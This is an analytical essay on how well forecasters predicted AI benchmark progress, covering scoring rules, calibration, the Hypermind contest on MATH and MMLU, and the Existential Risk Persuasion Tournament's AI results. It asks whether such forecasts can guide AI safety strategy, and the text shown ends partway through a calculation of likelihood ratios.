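# Forecasters' underestimation of AI progress, and whether forecasts can still guide AI safety strategy

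## Why forecasts stand in for feedback, and how they are scored

Judgmental forecasting means assigning numerical probabilities to future events by weighing evidence and argument, usually where a statistical model alone is not enough. In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions. Each question has rules for how it will be settled, or "resolved", and the organisers score the forecasters once the outcomes are known. Since 2021, several tournaments have asked about artificial intelligence, such as how well the best system will do on a mathematics test by the following June, or how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm, read the forecasts closely, and some plan their careers and budgets around them.

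AI safety strategists rely on forecasts because they mostly can't learn whether a plan works by trying it. A carmaker with a bad brake design finds out on the test track or, at worst, from a handful of accidents and a recall. There is no comparable test of a plan for keeping AI systems under human control. The outcome strategists fear is rare and may be decades away, and if it happens, there may be nobody left to revise the plan. Years without a disaster provide little evidence either, since a good strategy and a useless one look the same until the danger arrives.

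Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that when there are no comparable past cases to count, as with the risk of a war with North Korea, decision-makers have to rely on beliefs stated as probabilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) is an extreme case. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and RAND staff checked, that AGI would be a one-time event, so nobody has a track record of predicting it.

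Forecast-based feedback fills the gap by using forecasts, or changes in them, to judge whether a strategy is sound before anyone can see its outcome. A funder might ask a panel for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and then for the same probability given that governments adopt some licensing rule (a conditional forecast). If the second probability is much lower, the rule looks worth pushing for. The funder is judging the rule by the difference between two forecasts, before anyone knows whether a catastrophe will happen, whereas car safety measures can be judged by their results. This works if the forecasters are good at estimating such probabilities.

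The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models beat expectations on three well-known tests, and that the forecasters with the best records elsewhere underestimated progress the most. If forecasters got the technology wrong, perhaps their opinion of what would make it safe isn't worth having. But the error could also be a sign that scoring works, since we can measure it only because forecasters wrote their numbers down in advance. Most commentators on AI don't make predictions that can be checked this way. Which reading is right depends a good deal on how large the misses were and on whether forecasters did better after seeing them.

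### Superforecasters and domain experts

The word "superforecaster" comes from a contest unrelated to AI. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university-based teams to compete at predicting world events. The teams forecast, for example, whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with forecasts from thousands of online volunteers.

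After the first year, the project put its 60 best performers, about the top 2%, in five teams of twelve. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) used the second year to test whether these people had just been lucky. If so, their accuracy should have drifted back towards the average, but it didn't. On the tournament's scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score, their forecasts from a question's first week averaged 0.25. Untrained volunteers working alone averaged 0.46, and ordinary volunteers with both training and a team averaged 0.40. By a question's last week, the figures were 0.07, 0.26 and 0.16. Some of the gap must come from putting strong forecasters together rather than from individual talent, but forecasting clearly involves skill. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of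 AI, reports in its summary *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that forecasters' accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, and that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status.

However, the superforecasters' record comes from questions that stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. AI Impacts warns that the findings may not carry over to technological progress or to more distant events, and cites Tetlock's view that there is no evidence anyone can predict geopolitics or economics ten years out, beyond the very obvious. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Leech and Yagudin (2022) reviewed the studies and found strong evidence that skilled forecasters outperform the general public and simple statistical models, but surprisingly little evidence that they outperform experts.

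A domain expert in these contests is someone the organisers recruited for knowledge of a field such as AI or virology, rather than for a forecasting record. An AI researcher may know which training method is about to succeed but have no practice at turning that knowledge into a sensible probability. For AGI, Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give domain experts and how much to give forecasters chosen for their record.

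### Scoring a probability

Forecasts must be stated as numbers to be scored, but officials often prefer words. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put the odds of a successful invasion of Cuba at about 30% and told President Kennedy the plan had a "fair chance". Kennedy allegedly took this to mean the odds were higher, according to a 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues.

Two formulas do most of the scoring. Let p be the forecast probability of an event, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

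Brier score = (p − x)²

Log loss = −ln(p) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Lower Brier scores and log losses are better. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 10% chance and another gave it 25%. Their Brier scores are 0.90² = 0.81 and 0.75² = 0.56, and their log losses are 2.30 and 1.39. Both are penalized heavily for calling the event unlikely, but the second is penalized less because they gave it a higher probability.

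| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log loss, event happens | Brier, no event | Log loss, no event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 1.39 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Published scores are not always on the same scale. The IARPA tournament added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score on a yes/no question, so 0.81 becomes 1.62. *Who has the best probabilities* (MacKay, 2025) flips the sign so that higher is better.

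Both formulas are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who believes the probability is b and reports p expects a score of b(1 − b) + (p − b)², which is smallest when p equals b. Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome looks just as reasonable but can reward dishonesty. Someone who believes 10% then expects a score of 0.18 for reporting 10%, but only 0.10 for reporting zero. Prizes can also encourage dishonest forecasts, even under a proper rule. MacKay, who has played in the football prediction contests of the mathematics department at the University of York, notes that under a winner-takes-all prize the players in second and third place gain by exaggerating near the end.

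The choice between the two scores matters most for unlikely events, which are the ones AI safety is concerned with. If a forecaster always gives a 1% chance to events that happen one time in ten, their average Brier score is about 9% worse than if they had correctly said 10%, while their average log loss is about 44% worse. The Brier score therefore gives only a small penalty for almost entirely neglecting a real risk. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), which introduced a set of forecasting questions for AI systems, also argues that common forecasting metrics penalize people too little for ignoring extreme events and reward them too little for foreseeing one.

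### Medians, percentiles and calibration

For a quantity such as next year's best score on a test, forecasters give a probability distribution rather than a single probability. They think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below the distribution's median, and they see a 95% chance that it will be no higher than the 95th percentile. If a forecaster's median is 60% and their 95th percentile is 80%, and the best system then scores 80%, the outcome "fell at the 95th percentile", which means the forecaster had given only a one-in-twenty chance to any higher score.

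Underestimation here means that the outcome was above the forecast's median. This should happen half the time, so one underestimate doesn't show that a forecaster is bad. An underestimate is severe when the outcome lands in the upper tail of the forecast distribution. A forecaster's record shows poor forecasting when outcomes keep landing on the same side of the median or land in the tails far too often.

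Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The usual check is to collect all the events a forecaster put at around 30%, count how many came true, and do the same for the other levels. A planner who acts on a stated 5% is relying on calibration, but it is only part of forecasting skill. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

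### How much a miss proves

Events forecast at 10% should happen one time in ten. When one of them happens, the forecaster may have been badly off, or may have been right about the odds and unlucky, and a single outcome isn't enough to tell which.

A single miss is still some evidence that a forecaster is miscalibrated. Suppose a forecaster is either calibrated or gives 10% to events that happen half the time. An event given 10% is five times as likely to happen in the second case, so if it does happen, an observer who thought the two cases equally likely should now favor the second by five to one. Two unrelated misses raise the odds to 25 to one. But if the two events have a correlation of 0.5, because the same cause tends to bring about both, a calibrated forecaster would see both happen about one time in 18 instead of one in 100. The second miss then raises the odds only from five to one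 to about seven to one.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a handy formula for this. The paper is about drawing repeated answers from an AI model, but the algebra holds for any set of yes/no outcomes that are equally likely and equally correlated. With n outcomes and a correlation of ρ between any two, the effective number of independent ones is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four questions with a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent questions, and a thousand of them would still provide less than two. This problem is likely to arise with AI benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems on which researchers score AI systems, because one better model can raise the top result on several of them in the same week. *ForecastBench* (2024), a running test of how well AI systems themselves forecast, treats its questions as independent and notes that this could overstate its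 confidence. Its questions come from many different fields, which should limit the overstatement, but a contest with three or four questions about language models lacks that variety.

Crowds have the same problem. An aggregate forecast, usually the median of many people's forecasts, tends to beat most of the individual forecasts because people's separate mistakes cancel, but averaging doesn't remove the mistakes they share. If the errors of a hundred forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts helps about as much as averaging those of two people whose errors are independent. If a whole panel wrongly assumes that AI progress will slow down next year, it will produce a confident median that is wrong in the same direction as its members' forecasts.

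Ranking forecasters takes more data than most people would guess. MacKay calculates how often a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off would outscore one who knows the true probabilities. If the true probability of every question is 50%, the worse forecaster wins 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400. When two forecasters typically differ by about ten points, he suggests treating a gap in their average Brier scores as a difference in skill only if it exceeds 0.02 over 100 questions. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.04 over 25 questions. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), David Aldous similarly warns, based on simulated contests, that doing well in a tournament is weaker evidence of ability than designers of forecasting schemes have tended to assume.

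### The tests that recur

Much of the scoring of AI forecasts relies on four tests. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, and a system has to produce the final answer itself instead of picking from a list. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, including law and medicine. QuALITY is also multiple-choice, but its questions are about passages of several thousand words and can't be answered by skimming. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school students, who write full proofs for six new problems over two days. Forecasters have mostly had to predict when an AI would reach its gold-medal standard.

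MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are now too easy to separate the leading models. According to Sarma and colleagues, GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU when the test appeared in 2020, against roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. The top score has so little room left to rise that even a forecaster who underestimates AI progress can no longer be very wrong about it. An accurate forecast of next year's top MMLU score would therefore be almost no evidence that forecasters have stopped underestimating progress.

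## The Hypermind benchmark contest, 2021–2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley whose research group had released the MATH test, set up a contest to predict how quickly AI would improve. He ran it on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from AI, paid for the contest, probably through the $147,180 contract it lists in *Hypermind* (2021).

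Forecasters in the contest predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2 and adversarial CIFAR-10. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in short videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can sort small photographs into ten categories after their pixels have been subtly altered to fool it. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool and drew 60 to 70 forecasters. Because they entered probability distributions instead of single guesses, Steinhardt could check both how far the crowd's median was from the result and whether the result fell inside the crowd's 90% interval, the range the crowd gave a 90% chance of containing it.

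Hypermind apparently let anyone sign up, so the contest wasn't strictly a test of superforecasters. Steinhardt later said that the forecasters either hadn't seemed especially good at AI questions or hadn't tried very hard. He would probably have used Good Judgment, the home of the original superforecasters, if the funding had worked differently.

### The first year

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
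| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The biggest surprise was the result on MATH. The best score was 6.9% when the contest began, and the crowd expected it to rise by about six points in the first year. It rose by 43, nearly reaching three years early the 52% that the forecasters had predicted for June 2025. Even the 52% forecast had startled Steinhardt, who wrote in 2021 that he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have included 50%.

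The best score on MMLU started at about 50%. The crowd expected it to rise by seven points, but it rose by about 18. If forecasters are calibrated and their questions are unrelated, two or more of four results should fall outside the 90% intervals only about 5% of the time. The misses on MATH and MMLU therefore suggest that the Hypermind crowd was poorly calibrated. They are weaker evidence than they would be if the two results were unrelated, because large language models set both records.

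Adversarial CIFAR-10 was the only one of the four benchmarks where progress was slower than the crowd forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because robustness to attack is closer to a safety property than what the other three measure. But this is a single benchmark, and the shortfall was under four points and within the forecast interval, so it is weak evidence that safety in general lags behind expectations. Still, raising every AI forecast would have made this one less accurate.

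### The record that arrived on the last day

Google's Minerva, the language model that scored 50.3% on MATH, came out on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt says he was told this was a coincidence. If the question had resolved a day earlier, the best score would still have been 6.9%, unchanged since March 2021, and the 12.7% forecast would have slightly overestimated progress.

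*Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) explains how Minerva beat the forecast. Google further trained PaLM, its largest language model, on scientific papers and web pages full of mathematics, which had often been filtered out of earlier training sets. Minerva writes out its reasoning before it answers. It also solves each problem many times and gives the most common final answer, because there are usually more ways to get a problem wrong than to get it right. This voting added almost 17 points. Without it, Minerva would have scored about 33%, still far above the forecast.

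The one-day margin does not really excuse the crowd. If Google had waited until July, the miss would have shown up a year later, since the crowd's 2021 forecast for June 2023 was 21% and the result was 69.6%. The forecasters had expected a smooth climb that would speed up towards 2025, but scores did not improve for fifteen months and then jumped. A contest with only one deadline could have made the forecasters look either too bold or far too timid, depending on when one company published, which is a good reason to ask the same question for several years running.

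The date did not affect the MMLU result, because DeepMind's Gopher had already passed the June forecast by scoring 60.0% in December 2021. DeepMind's Chinchilla then reached 67.5% in March 2022.

### Did the contest's design cause the misses?

The prizes were small. Steinhardt divides $5,000 by the number of participants and gets about $80 per person per benchmark, or $20 for each yearly question. The first round was probably worth less, because the total prize money rose from $3,000 for 2022 to $12,000 for 2025. The contest had six questions, two of them about computing power, so if Hypermind split the 2022 money evenly, each question paid out $500, or less than $10 per participant.

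Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, so some forecasters couldn't express how unsure they were. Eli Lifland, who took part, complained about this in 2021 and told readers to look mostly at his medians. He was a strong forecaster by most measures, and was first on the overall leaderboard of INFER, another forecasting platform, according to his *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022). After the results came in, he thought there was a 40% chance that a less restrictive interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. On the MATH question, he hadn't used all the width that Hypermind allowed, and he thought it 90% likely that Minerva's score would have been above his 95th percentile even with such an interface.

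The width limit may explain why the MMLU result fell outside the interval, but not why the median was ten points too low. Forecasters severely underestimated the MATH result regardless of the interface, though a single day determined whether that result fell in the first year.

Lifland finished the 2022 round 70th out of 146, slightly above average, even though his forecasts for MATH and MMLU were far off and more pessimistic than the crowd's. This suggests that very few forecasters did well on those two questions.

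That leaves the possibility that the forecasters didn't know enough about AI. Steinhardt could check this separately because he had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. They used a different tool, which put no limits on the shape of the distribution. They gave AI systems only about a one-in-four chance of scoring higher than 50.3% by 2026, and Minerva reached that score four years early.

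Samotsvety never gave a number for 2022, but because the best score can't go down, they couldn't have given it more than a 25% chance of reaching 50.3% that year without contradicting themselves, and presumably they would have given far less. They also seem to have been more pessimistic than the Hypermind crowd, whose median was 52% for 2025, a year sooner. Steinhardt had got forecasters who were better paid, had a better tool and were more interested in AI, but their forecast was further off. Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, so his forecast and the group's aren't fully independent checks.

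AI researchers might have done better, but nobody has produced a forecast from 2021 to show it. Steinhardt expected slower progress on MATH than the crowd, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected even slower progress. When his group released the test, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. These are recollections rather than recorded probabilities, so they can't show how researchers would have scored, but they make it hard to argue that the crowd failed because it ignored the experts.

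Some evidence available in 2021 pointed the other way. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. In his retrospective, Lifland lists neglecting such cases among his mistakes. He notes that AI systems passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, about a year and a half after its release. He also thinks he underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find after GPT-3 drew so many people to work on language models.

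### The second year

Steinhardt had encouraged his colleagues to write down forecasts for 2023, and in July 2022 he published his own, which came out of a one-hour session with his research group. The reasoning behind the MATH forecast shows what goes into a decent forecast of this kind.

The group first extrapolated the trend in MATH scores, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021. At that pace, the record would reach 85% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early jump, so they guessed that the pace would fall to 60% of that rate, which gave 71%. Then they listed improvements that researchers could still make to Minerva, such as a better way of choosing among its many attempts at a problem. They estimated a gain of 21 points if some large company tried, which also gave 71%. They put the chance of no significant progress at 12%, based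 on how often laboratories had been publishing major language models.

Steinhardt then looked at Metaculus, a website that publishes a combined forecast from anyone who takes part. Its median for MATH was 74%, so he raised his own forecast to 73%. He left his MMLU forecast at 82%, which was close to the Metaculus figure. Hypermind's medians at the time were much lower, at 64.1% for MATH and 72.5% for MMLU.

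The results were 69.6% for MATH and 86.4% for MMLU, both from GPT-4 or a system that OpenAI had built on it. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. A result near the 50th percentile is about as good as a forecaster can hope for, so Steinhardt did well in the second year after the first had badly surprised him. His MATH forecast would have been closer still if he had ignored Metaculus and stuck with 71%.

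He also reviewed his reasons. Scores on MATH had risen by about 19 points (his own breakdown adds up to 18). He attributes eleven points to GPT-4 being larger than Minerva, having more training data, and balancing the two better. He attributes another eight to extra training on step-by-step solutions, and subtracts one because GPT-4 had seen less specialised mathematics. These are guesses, as OpenAI has published little about how it trained GPT-4. Still, most of these factors had been on his list a year before, so his good score doesn't look like pure luck. He had mainly overlooked that the next models would be trained on more data as well as being larger.

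Hypermind's forecasters did badly on MMLU again, with a result well beyond the range they had considered likely. This miss is harder to excuse than the first because they could change their forecasts until 14 August 2022, four weeks after Steinhardt had publicly called their median too low and explained why. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the whole exam, but Minerva beat it by 20 points on the science and mathematics questions, which make up a third of the exam. Using each model for its best subjects would have given a score of about 74%, which was higher than the Hypermind median for the following summer. Hypermind did better on MATH, where Steinhardt gave it credit for a distribution that was narrow and still contained the result.

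A contest participant replied to Steinhardt's post with some possible reasons. The participant thought that Hypermind's traders were less informed, and that the site's display of the current record next to each question may have anchored people who knew little about AI to low numbers. The participant had stayed out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before OpenAI announced it. Confidentiality probably kept other well-informed people out too, and public forecasts of what laboratories will release next lack their knowledge.

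### How much the ranking is worth

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus first, slightly ahead of himself. He put the AI experts from a large 2022 forecasting tournament third, that tournament's superforecasters fourth, and Hypermind's crowd last. If this ranking is right, knowledge of AI had started to matter more than general forecasting skill.

But Steinhardt relied on only two questions. MacKay calculates that a difference in average Brier score over two yes/no questions would have to exceed about 0.14 to suggest a difference in skill, compared with 0.02 over a hundred. Questions about a quantity provide more information than yes/no questions, but two are still very few, as Steinhardt acknowledges.

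There is even less evidence for the middle of the ranking. The 2022 tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so he had no results to score its experts and superforecasters against. Instead, he judged their 2024 forecasts by how well they agreed with newer forecasts on Metaculus, which is a reasonable stopgap but assumes that Metaculus was right.

The top entrants were also not independent of each other, since Steinhardt had adjusted his MATH forecast towards the Metaculus median. He had also commissioned the original questions, and the rules for MATH left any ambiguous case to his judgement. He called this arrangement "a bit sketchy" at the time. There's no sign that it affected the outcome, but the rule on training data did. OpenAI's researchers had also reported a MATH score about ten points higher, from a system trained on data the rules didn't allow. If that score had counted, the question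 would have resolved near 80%, and both Metaculus and Steinhardt would have underestimated progress on MATH.

The last community forecast in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) was too high. Its median was 76.3%, and the result, 69.6%, was just below the range of 70.7% to 79.5% that forecasters had given a 50% chance. For MMLU, the final median in *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022) was 86.6%, which was almost exactly right. But the forecasts from July 2022 are a better test, because OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, and anyone forecasting after that only had to guess whether another model would beat it by the end of June.

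### The questions for 2024 and 2025

Metaculus wrote its questions to resolve in the same way as Hypermind's, but it was slow to resolve the last ones. Its MATH question closed in June 2025 and was still unresolved that October. Its MMLU question, due to resolve on 30 June 2025, was still unresolved in November.

*What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked Metaculus users to forecast the best result by 1 January 2025, and it resolved at 94.8%. The record for June 2025 must be at least that high, unless the Hypermind rules would exclude the system that scored 94.8%. The table compares the forecasts made before and after Minerva.

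| Date | Hypermind median, 2021 | Metaculus median, July 2022 | Best MATH score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | 12.7% | – | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | 83% | at least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 88% | at least 94.8% |

The 2021 forecast was still far too low for 2025. Its range for that year was about 40% to 60%, and although Hypermind's interface may have narrowed that range, the result was about 43 points above the median. The Metaculus forecast from July 2022 was much more accurate, though it was also at least seven points too low for 2025.

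The record was already 94.8% in January 2025, so the last Metaculus median for June, 97.2%, could hardly have been off by more than three points.

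## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, scored in 2025

The Hypermind crowd may simply have been the wrong people to ask. That excuse doesn't work for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 and had proven superforecasters and domain experts argue over their forecasts for four months. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) organised it mainly to estimate the chance that AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change will cause a global catastrophe by 2100. But it also asked dozens of short-run questions, including the best scores on MATH and MMLU, to find out whether people who are right about the near future hold distinctive views on the distant one. (So far they don't, and the next batch of questions is due in 2030.)

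### How the tournament worked

The XPT had 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023, a post co-written with FRI) gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other accounts reverse the two numbers. The experts came mostly from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. Some specialised in AI, others in fields such as nuclear weapons and biological threats, or in existential risk generally.

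FRI counts 172 questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts to weigh the benefits of science against its dangers, counts 59. The counts probably differ because many questions asked for forecasts at several dates. One asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100 that AGI exists.

Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate, after which everyone forecast again. In the fourth and final stage, participants could revise their forecasts once more. Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

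FRI paid for both accuracy and persuasion. It could score forecasts for 2024 against the outcomes, but waiting until 2100 to award prizes was impractical. For the long-run questions it therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. This might encourage some people to guess the conventional view, but it doesn't affect the short-run results. FRI also awarded prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

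Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and some found it tedious. In a reply to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), one participant recalls that one pandemic forecast took about 90 minutes and that teammates often took more than a week to give feedback, by which time the participant had forgotten most of the details. According to another reply, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out.

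The experts were also unrepresentative of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated advanced AI as a serious danger.

Teams also had to write the main arguments behind their members' forecasts. On the arrival of advanced AI, some members pointed out that recent progress had been faster than predicted and might continue as developers built larger models. Others replied that this argument put too much weight on the last few years, and that AI would need new breakthroughs. The forecasters had evidently heard the case for expecting fast progress, even if many didn't accept it.

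The debate changed few minds on any topic, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. One question asked when the first advanced AI would arrive, defined by four tests including a two-hour conversation in which the system passes for human. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' estimates grew by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two people could have caused the increase.

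New results may have changed forecasts more than arguments did. The superforecasters' first forecasts for the best MATH score in 2024, mostly from around July 2022, had a 95th percentile of only 55%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt attributes the low forecasts to their failure to foresee Minerva, whose score of 50.3% was published close to the deadline for first forecasts. He suspects the AI experts did better partly because they had heard about it in time. By October the superforecasters had raised their forecasts substantially. At least one participant had also read about Hypermind's first-year results by then, and took them "as a warning to not underestimate future progress".

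### The AI results

FRI scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results, and how many times higher the experts' probability was.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
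| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | – |

Nobody entered the benchmark probabilities directly. Forecasters gave a median and other percentiles for each score, and the probability of the result is the share of the resulting distribution at or above the actual score. (The share at exactly one score is close to zero however good the forecast is, so it wouldn't be much use.)

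For example, the AI experts' median MATH forecast for 2024 was 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. If the best system had scored 90%, that would be two-thirds of the way from 80% to 95%. Linear interpolation would then place the score two-thirds of the way from the 50th to the 95th percentile, at the 80th. This means the experts would have given a 20% chance to a score of 90% or more. A smooth curve would give a slightly different figure.

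For the Olympiad, forecasters gave a distribution over years, and the probability is the share that falls in 2025 or earlier. The superforecasters' median year for an AI winning gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, when a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems.

The superforecasters severely underestimated progress on three of the four questions. The results fell at about the 91st percentile of their forecasts on MATH, the 93rd on MMLU and the 98th on the Olympiad, but only the 80th on QuALITY. The experts also underestimated progress on all four, but mostly less severely. The results fell at the 79th percentile of their forecasts on MATH, the 75th on MMLU and the 57th on QuALITY, none of which is very unusual. They did badly only on the Olympiad, where the result fell at the 91st percentile.

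If forecasters are calibrated, an outcome is equally likely to fall at any percentile of their distribution, so the averages in the last row of the table should be around 50%. With four unrelated questions, a calibrated group would average 9.7% or less about once in a thousand tries, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. These questions are related, so both averages are weaker evidence of miscalibration than those odds suggest. The 38 questions also included other indicators of AI progress, and FRI may have chosen these four because the misses were large. Even so, bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the superforecasters' average.

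These results also test Steinhardt's 2023 ranking, which had to rely on newer Metaculus forecasts instead of outcomes. Those forecasts gave about a 50% chance that the MMLU result would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and about a 25% chance for MATH. FRI's figures imply that both results were close to the 95th percentile but not above it. Steinhardt was right to rank the AI experts ahead of the superforecasters on these benchmarks, but the superforecasters did a little less badly than the Metaculus forecasts had suggested they might.

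### Hydrogen, carbon capture and the overall scores

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Green hydrogen, made with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

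The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, which helps explain why the two groups had similar overall accuracy despite differing so much on AI. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles on a bell curve. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

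The four AI results make up only about a tenth of the overall score. If the experts had been one standard deviation more accurate than the superforecasters on each of them, they would still lose that lead by being 0.12 standard deviations less accurate on each of the other 34 questions, a gap almost impossible to notice on any single question.

FRI compared the superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own fields, so the experts' overall score averages AI specialists' good forecasts on MMLU with other specialists' forecasts about energy or weapons. The overall tie between experts and superforecasters therefore doesn't show that AI specialists and superforecasters are equally good at forecasting AI. It also doesn't show that the two groups are equally skilled in general, because 38 questions are too few to reveal a modest difference.

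Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the tournament's 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend.

FRI explains that the questions suited these formulas because many were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. But on MATH, the record rose from 50.3% when the tournament closed to 94.8% by the start of 2025, so a forecast of no change would have been more than 40 points too low. The experts' median forecast of 80% was much closer.

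Extrapolating the trend would have predicted progress on MATH better than the experts did. At the 2.9 points a month that Steinhardt's group calculated in July 2022, the record would have reached 100% by the end of 2023. That was too fast, but 100% is closer than the experts' median to the 94.8% reached a year later.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There is weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of "no change", but none that it beat trend extrapolation. Users of such forecasts should therefore prefer the median to one person's opinion, and should want a good reason before accepting a median that departs from the trend. Taking the median doesn't fix the underestimation of AI progress, though, because the probabilities in the table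 are already group forecasts and were still too low.

### How strongly the AI results favor the experts

The experts gave each of the four AI results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. This factor, called a likelihood ratio, measures how far a result should shift someone's trust from one group's forecasts to the other's. An observer who had trusted both groups equally should favor the experts by 3.5 to one after seeing the MMLU result. If the four questions were independent, the observer could multiply the ratios:

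2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The multiplication that gives odds of 65 to one is valid only if learning one result would give a forecaster no reason to change their forecasts for the others. If so, even someone who had trusted the superforecasters ten times as much as the experts would now favor the experts by more than six to one.

The four questions fail that test. Large language models produced the surprising scores on all three benchmarks, and one new model can break several records at once, as GPT-4 did in 2023. MATH and the Olympiad both use competition mathematics, so a training method that helps with one will probably help with the other. Anyone who believed that language models were about to stop improving would also have underestimated progress on all four questions.

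Suppose the questions were as closely related as possible, so that any world with Olympiad gold by 2025 would also have benchmark scores at least as high as the actual ones. The probability of all four results would then equal the probability of the gold medal alone, 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The three benchmarks would add no evidence, and the odds in the experts' favor would be 3.7 to one instead of 65 to one.

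The truth is probably between those extremes. The formula for the effective number of independent questions, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), can be used to estimate roughly where. Four ratios of 2.84 would also multiply to about 65, so each effective question contributes a factor of about 2.84.

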